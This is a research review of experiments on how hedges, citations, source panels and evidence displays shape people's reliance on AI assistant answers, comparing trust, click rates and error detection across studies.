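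If an assistant marks only some of its doubtful statements, readers may conclude that it has checked the rest. Researchers who study news warnings call this the implied truth effect. A warning on one false headline makes an unmarked false headline more believable.

Turkish grammar shows how an unmarked statement can acquire a meaning. According to Ataman-Devrim and colleagues, -di is a neutral past tense that suggests first-hand knowledge only because the speaker could have chosen -miş. An AI assistant's plain statements may sound authoritative even without such a contrast. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on plain AI answers than on ones that expressed certainty.

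The two hedging experiments show how people treated unhedged statements when other statements had hedges, though they were not designed to test the implied truth effect. The first two rows below cover both right and wrong answers, while the last two cover only wrong placements.

| Experiment | Measure | No hedges anywhere | Hedges on other statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | Agreement with unhedged answers | 80.9% | 79.5% |
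| Kim and colleagues, impersonal hedges | Agreement with unhedged answers | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, perfect hedges | Acceptance of unhedged errors | 51% | 37% |
| Poelitz and colleagues, the AI's own hedges | Acceptance of unhedged errors | 56% | 62% |

The second and fourth rows fit the implied truth effect, and the other two show the opposite. The rise in the fourth row was not statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues did not test the differences in the first two rows. The perfect hedges may have made people more suspicious of the AI in general, which would explain why they also rejected more of the errors that had no hedge.

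The effect may be stronger when people use labels to decide what to read carefully, as some users of U-Lens did. Marking every unchecked sentence could reduce the risk, but readers may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every sentence.

### Ground words in AI answers

Some published advice for product designers concentrates on confidence words. Microsoft suggests openings such as "I am 60% confident that...", "I am not entirely certain that..." and "I'm not sure, but it seems...". It cites the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which tested phrases like the last two but no percentages. None of these openings gives the basis for the answer. Microsoft also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire, and advises designers to test them with the product's users.

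No published experiment seems to have directly compared ground words with confidence words in AI answers, but the exact descriptions in the puzzle experiment hint at what one might find. They did not make the AI sound less confident, yet acceptance of wrong placements fell by 21 percentage points, while acceptance of right ones hardly changed. Adding perfect hedges reduced acceptance of wrong placements by another 21 points.

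The descriptions probably worked because people could compare them with their own instructions. "The council's notice gives 3 March" may help in the same way because it names a source that a resident can look for, which "I'm fairly sure it was 3 March" does not. But an assistant can invent a notice as easily as a date, whereas the researchers made sure that the descriptions were accurate.

In real conversations, assistants often mention evidence without showing it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections, the latest from October 2025. In 368,644 of these, a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Software detected references to research, experts, reports or other authorities in 31.9% of those answers, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. A small manual check found that about two-thirds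 of the detections were correct, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, not counting references the software missed. The collections may also have lost links that users originally saw, since only 0.5% of the recorded answers from Perplexity, a search assistant, contained a web address.

The study also compared how users replied. In 28.7% of these exchanges, users asked for support (evidence or confirmation) or disputed the answer. Both reactions were more common after answers that mentioned an authority. After answers with words of doubt, the ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher, and the same ratio for users who disputed the answer was 4% higher. When people wanted technical help, requests for support were 8% higher after answers with words of doubt, but disputes were 14% lower.

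These differences don't show that the words caused the reactions. An assistant may mention experts more often when the subject is controversial, and people may dispute such answers whatever the wording. Biswas and Lin also had no record of clicks or outside searches, so a user who silently confirmed the date in the council's notice would count as having accepted the answer without checking.

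## Citations and source panels: what users do with them

When an assistant tells a resident that Tanner's Reach footbridge closed on 3 March and links to the council's notice, experiments can track whether the resident opens the notice, and some also test whether opening it helps. A display can make people trust an assistant more without helping them accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Suppose residents accept 70% of an assistant's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and adding links raises both figures to 80%. They trust the assistant more but are no better at spotting its errors.

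### Whether citations raise trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Software found the citations by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer, so ChatGPT had not used them. For 87 people, the software instead showed random web addresses taken from other participants' questions.

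People trusted answers with citations significantly more than answers without them, and one citation had about the same effect as five. Random citations also raised trust, but less than relevant ones did. The comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, even though each person gave ten, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

People checked a citation, by moving the mouse over it to reveal its web address, in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and they trusted those answers less. When the citations they checked were random, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations (7.73). Ding and colleagues think people check when they already distrust an answer. Seeing an irrelevant address could also have reduced their trust, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations because people chose which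 citations to check.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, such as whether more gun control would reduce crime, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy each answer seemed. Adding references increased their trust and their willingness to share the answer. Whether the references were valid or invented made no difference. The effect of adding references was larger among people without a college degree. It was significant for only three of the nine questions when Li and Aral analysed them separately.

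In Ding and colleagues' experiment, but not in this one, the quality of the citations affected trust. Anyone who sees a random address from someone else's question can tell it is wrong, while an invented reference can look relevant until someone tries to open it.

References also made people click more and spend longer on the answer. But neither experiment tested whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

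### How often people open cited pages

Outside experiments, people seem to open cited pages even less often. The news site The Decoder describes a Pew Research Center study of nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked a source link inside it 1% of the time. If a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary search results, Pew counted a click on it as a click in the summary, so the true figure may be lower.

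Google called the Pew study's methodology flawed and its searches unrepresentative, as quoted in PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. A different mix of searches could change the figure for how often users open a source, but the figure would have to rise enormously before the behavior could be called common.

Google's objection is stronger for another Pew finding, that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of those without. Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries, Google showed AI results for 49% of questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website. Someone who types the name of a bank would click through to its site with or without a summary, so part of the gap would probably exist anyway.

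Someone who only wants to know how long a film is may have no reason to open a source, so a low click rate doesn't prove that people were careless. To find out whether sources help, researchers need answers they know to be right or wrong.

### Sources compared with explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details), and some with links to three sources. The sources were all real and mostly accurate.

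| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(With nothing added, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

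Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant. People shown sources still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

The best display depends on how often the assistant is right, because people shown sources alone catch more of its errors than people shown both explanations and sources, but also reject more of its right answers. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone. The combination does better whenever the assistant is right more than about 57% of the time.

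Sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When it was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Measuring only confidence would have made sources look harmful, even though people's answers had improved.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. They agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. In one contradictory explanation, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were contradictory, each for a different question, so other features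 of those questions may explain part of the difference.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one for all four of their cited answers. When Theta was wrong, the results were as follows:

| Situation | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| No sources shown | 19.5% |
| Sources shown, none opened | 24.2% |
| Sources shown, at least one opened | 37.0% |

People who opened a source tended to give better answers, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer because it conflicted with the sources. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful already. Most who clicked still got the question wrong, so opening an accurate page doesn't guarantee that a reader will find the relevant sentence or believe it over the assistant.

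### Evidence beside the answer

Researchers can make checking easier by showing the evidence in the same window. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Show me the evidence*, with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

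In this experiment, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, people clicked 10–28% of the time.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong. They distinguished right from wrong output much better than participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks were different. Every group also had access to the evidence, so the study can't show how much the evidence helped. The certainty percentages also influenced people, who used 62.6% of high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of low-certainty ones.

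People checked less when the system gave a longer written explanation. When it only restated its verdict and certainty, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% for two kinds of longer explanation. The people given longer explanations did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Some may have learned enough from the explanation, or from one document, to decide.

Participants complained because the documents did not name their sources. Some tried to judge a document's reliability by its style, and several took statistics as a good sign. Unreliable sources can also contain statistics, so a source panel should name the publisher as well as quote the text.

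Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three aids for checking answers that an AI had extracted from articles about threatened animals. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong by design. One group could open the whole article as a PDF. Another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written verdict on whether the article supported it.

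| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI that extracted the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

(The estimates follow from the published averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.)

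People who saw the AI verdict accepted most of the wrong answers. They also accepted nearly all the right ones, which were the majority, so their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the other two groups. The verdict group was the fastest and trusted the extracting AI most. In real use, they would accept more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the whole article.

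The verdicts were unusually one-sided, however, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, even the wrong ones. It sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model instructed to look for errors might have helped people more, so the experiment is better evidence against one-sided justifications than against all AI checkers.

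The three paragraphs saved time without making people miss more errors, but they led people to reject more correct answers. A few paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a list or a summary. For these longer answers, people who saw the whole article were significantly more accurate than those who saw the AI verdict. They also seemed more accurate than those who saw the paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

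Matching answers to sources more closely doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail*, a system built by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then shows which claims in the answer have no match in the papers and which claims from the papers the answer leaves out. To test it, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about Mars missions. Each did one task with PaperTrail and another with ordinary citations that opened the relevant passage.

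| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the final text to the AI's draft (1 means no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust and usability fell significantly, but people kept about as much of the AI's draft as before. The guideline of 20 minutes per task and the system's slow responses probably contributed. One participant reported relying on the AI more because time was short.

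Keeping the AI's text is also an imperfect measure of overreliance. One participant who made no edits would count as completely reliant, despite asking the system several questions to verify the draft. The measure also treats fixing an error the same as introducing one. The experiment shows that detailed evidence can reduce trust without changing how much people edit, but it doesn't show whether they missed errors.

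PaperTrail's extraction software also missed claims. In tests on two collections of scientific claims, it found 62% of the claims it should have found in one and 88% in the other, so a researcher who relied on the display to reveal every omission would miss some.

### When checking is worth the effort

A simple calculation helps explain why people check in some settings and not in others. Let q be the reader's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, and L the loss from acting on it. Checking is worth its cost, c, when

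qdL > c.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 5% chance that the footbridge is open after all, and if it is, checking would reveal this 80% of the time. If the error would send her on a 20-minute detour, checking saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes on average, so it isn't worth spending a full minute on the council's notice. If the error would make her miss a job interview that she values at ten hours of her time, checking saves 24 minutes and is clearly worthwhile.

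A citation reduces c, the effort of checking, because she doesn't have to search for the notice. It can also reduce q, her estimate of the risk, because an answer with a citation looks more trustworthy. If the citation halves q, c has to fall by more than half before she has a stronger reason to check than she had without it.

This account fits the large gap between Warren and colleagues' experiment and the studies of links, since opening a document in the same window takes less effort than visiting another site and searching the page. People are also tempted to stop looking when a system answers them directly. In an experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), people with AI search finished faster and were more satisfied than people with ordinary search. Their decisions were about as accurate as the other group's when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when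 it was wrong.

The experimental task can also draw people's attention to evidence. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, and some concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a five-minute limit to draw attention back to the AI. Even the final task encouraged people to judge evidence, which someone looking up a bridge closure may not think about. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect of the setting. The source-clicking rate was 63.8% when 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

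None of these experiments varied the stakes, so the effect of stakes on checking is less certain. Participants generally received the same basic payment, or none, however well they judged the answers. People making real medical or legal decisions have more to lose and may check more, but they may also have less time, as the NASA researchers did.

Prior knowledge may also affect whether users pay attention to source information. Łajewska and Balog report that some participants ignored notes about an answer's sources when they felt confident they already understood the subject. Ignoring the notes is sensible if they're right, but a confident reader with a mistaken belief will also see little reason to check.

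Customers of a company's own chatbot may have even less reason to suspect an error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews evidence relevant to these chatbots, which people usually consult to complete a task, such as changing a booking. Customers can reasonably assume that the company stands behind the answer. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

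Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of these advisers, so they drew mostly on related research. They distinguish being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two scepticism. Researchers therefore often can't tell whether people who accept fewer wrong answers checked the answers or just became more suspicious.

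General suspicion makes people reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for general warnings that an AI can make mistakes. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail seem more promising. If warned that an assistant often gets construction dates wrong, the resident would know which sentence to check, whereas a general warning applies equally to the whole answer.

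### Do citations mislead or make checking possible?

The argument that citations mislead is based on findings that they make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are random or invented, and that few people open them. Commercial systems also often attach citations that don't support the claims beside them. If readers treat citations as proof, they will accept more false statements.

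The link between greater trust and accepting more wrong answers is poorly supported. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw sources but opened none accepted 75.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when there were no sources. The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to click, but it gives no sign that unopened sources made them accept more errors. Those sources were real and relevant, and neither of the experiments with random or invented citations measured whether people accepted more false answers as a result.

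The argument that citations help relies on some readers opening them. Suppose a citation makes people who don't open it accept more false answers, by b percentage points, and makes those who do open it accept fewer, by a points. If a share s of readers open it, the citation reduces the total number of accepted errors when

sa > (1 − s)b.

| Share of readers who open the evidence | How large a must be compared with b |
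|---|---|
| 1%, similar to clicks in Google's AI summaries | More than 99 times as large |
| 25%, similar to Kim and colleagues' experiment | More than 3 times as large |
| 64%, similar to Warren and colleagues' experiment | More than about 0.6 times as large |

With a 1% opening rate, even a small increase in misplaced trust could outweigh the benefit to the people who check. If most readers open the evidence, a citation can do more good than harm even if it misleads everyone else. (The 64% opened every document, so the share who opened the evidence for any one claim was probably higher.)

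Opening the evidence helps only if it can reveal the error. If the council's notice misprints the date, it will confirm the wrong one. Readers may miss the right information in a long document, and an AI-written justification may make the error seem correct.

In the footbridge example, a panel could quote the notice's sentence about the closure beside the date, so the resident could compare them in a few seconds. If the assistant also cited the notice for its invented claim about corrosion, a bare link would look as convincing as it does for the date. A panel would have no sentence to quote, because the notice doesn't mention corrosion.
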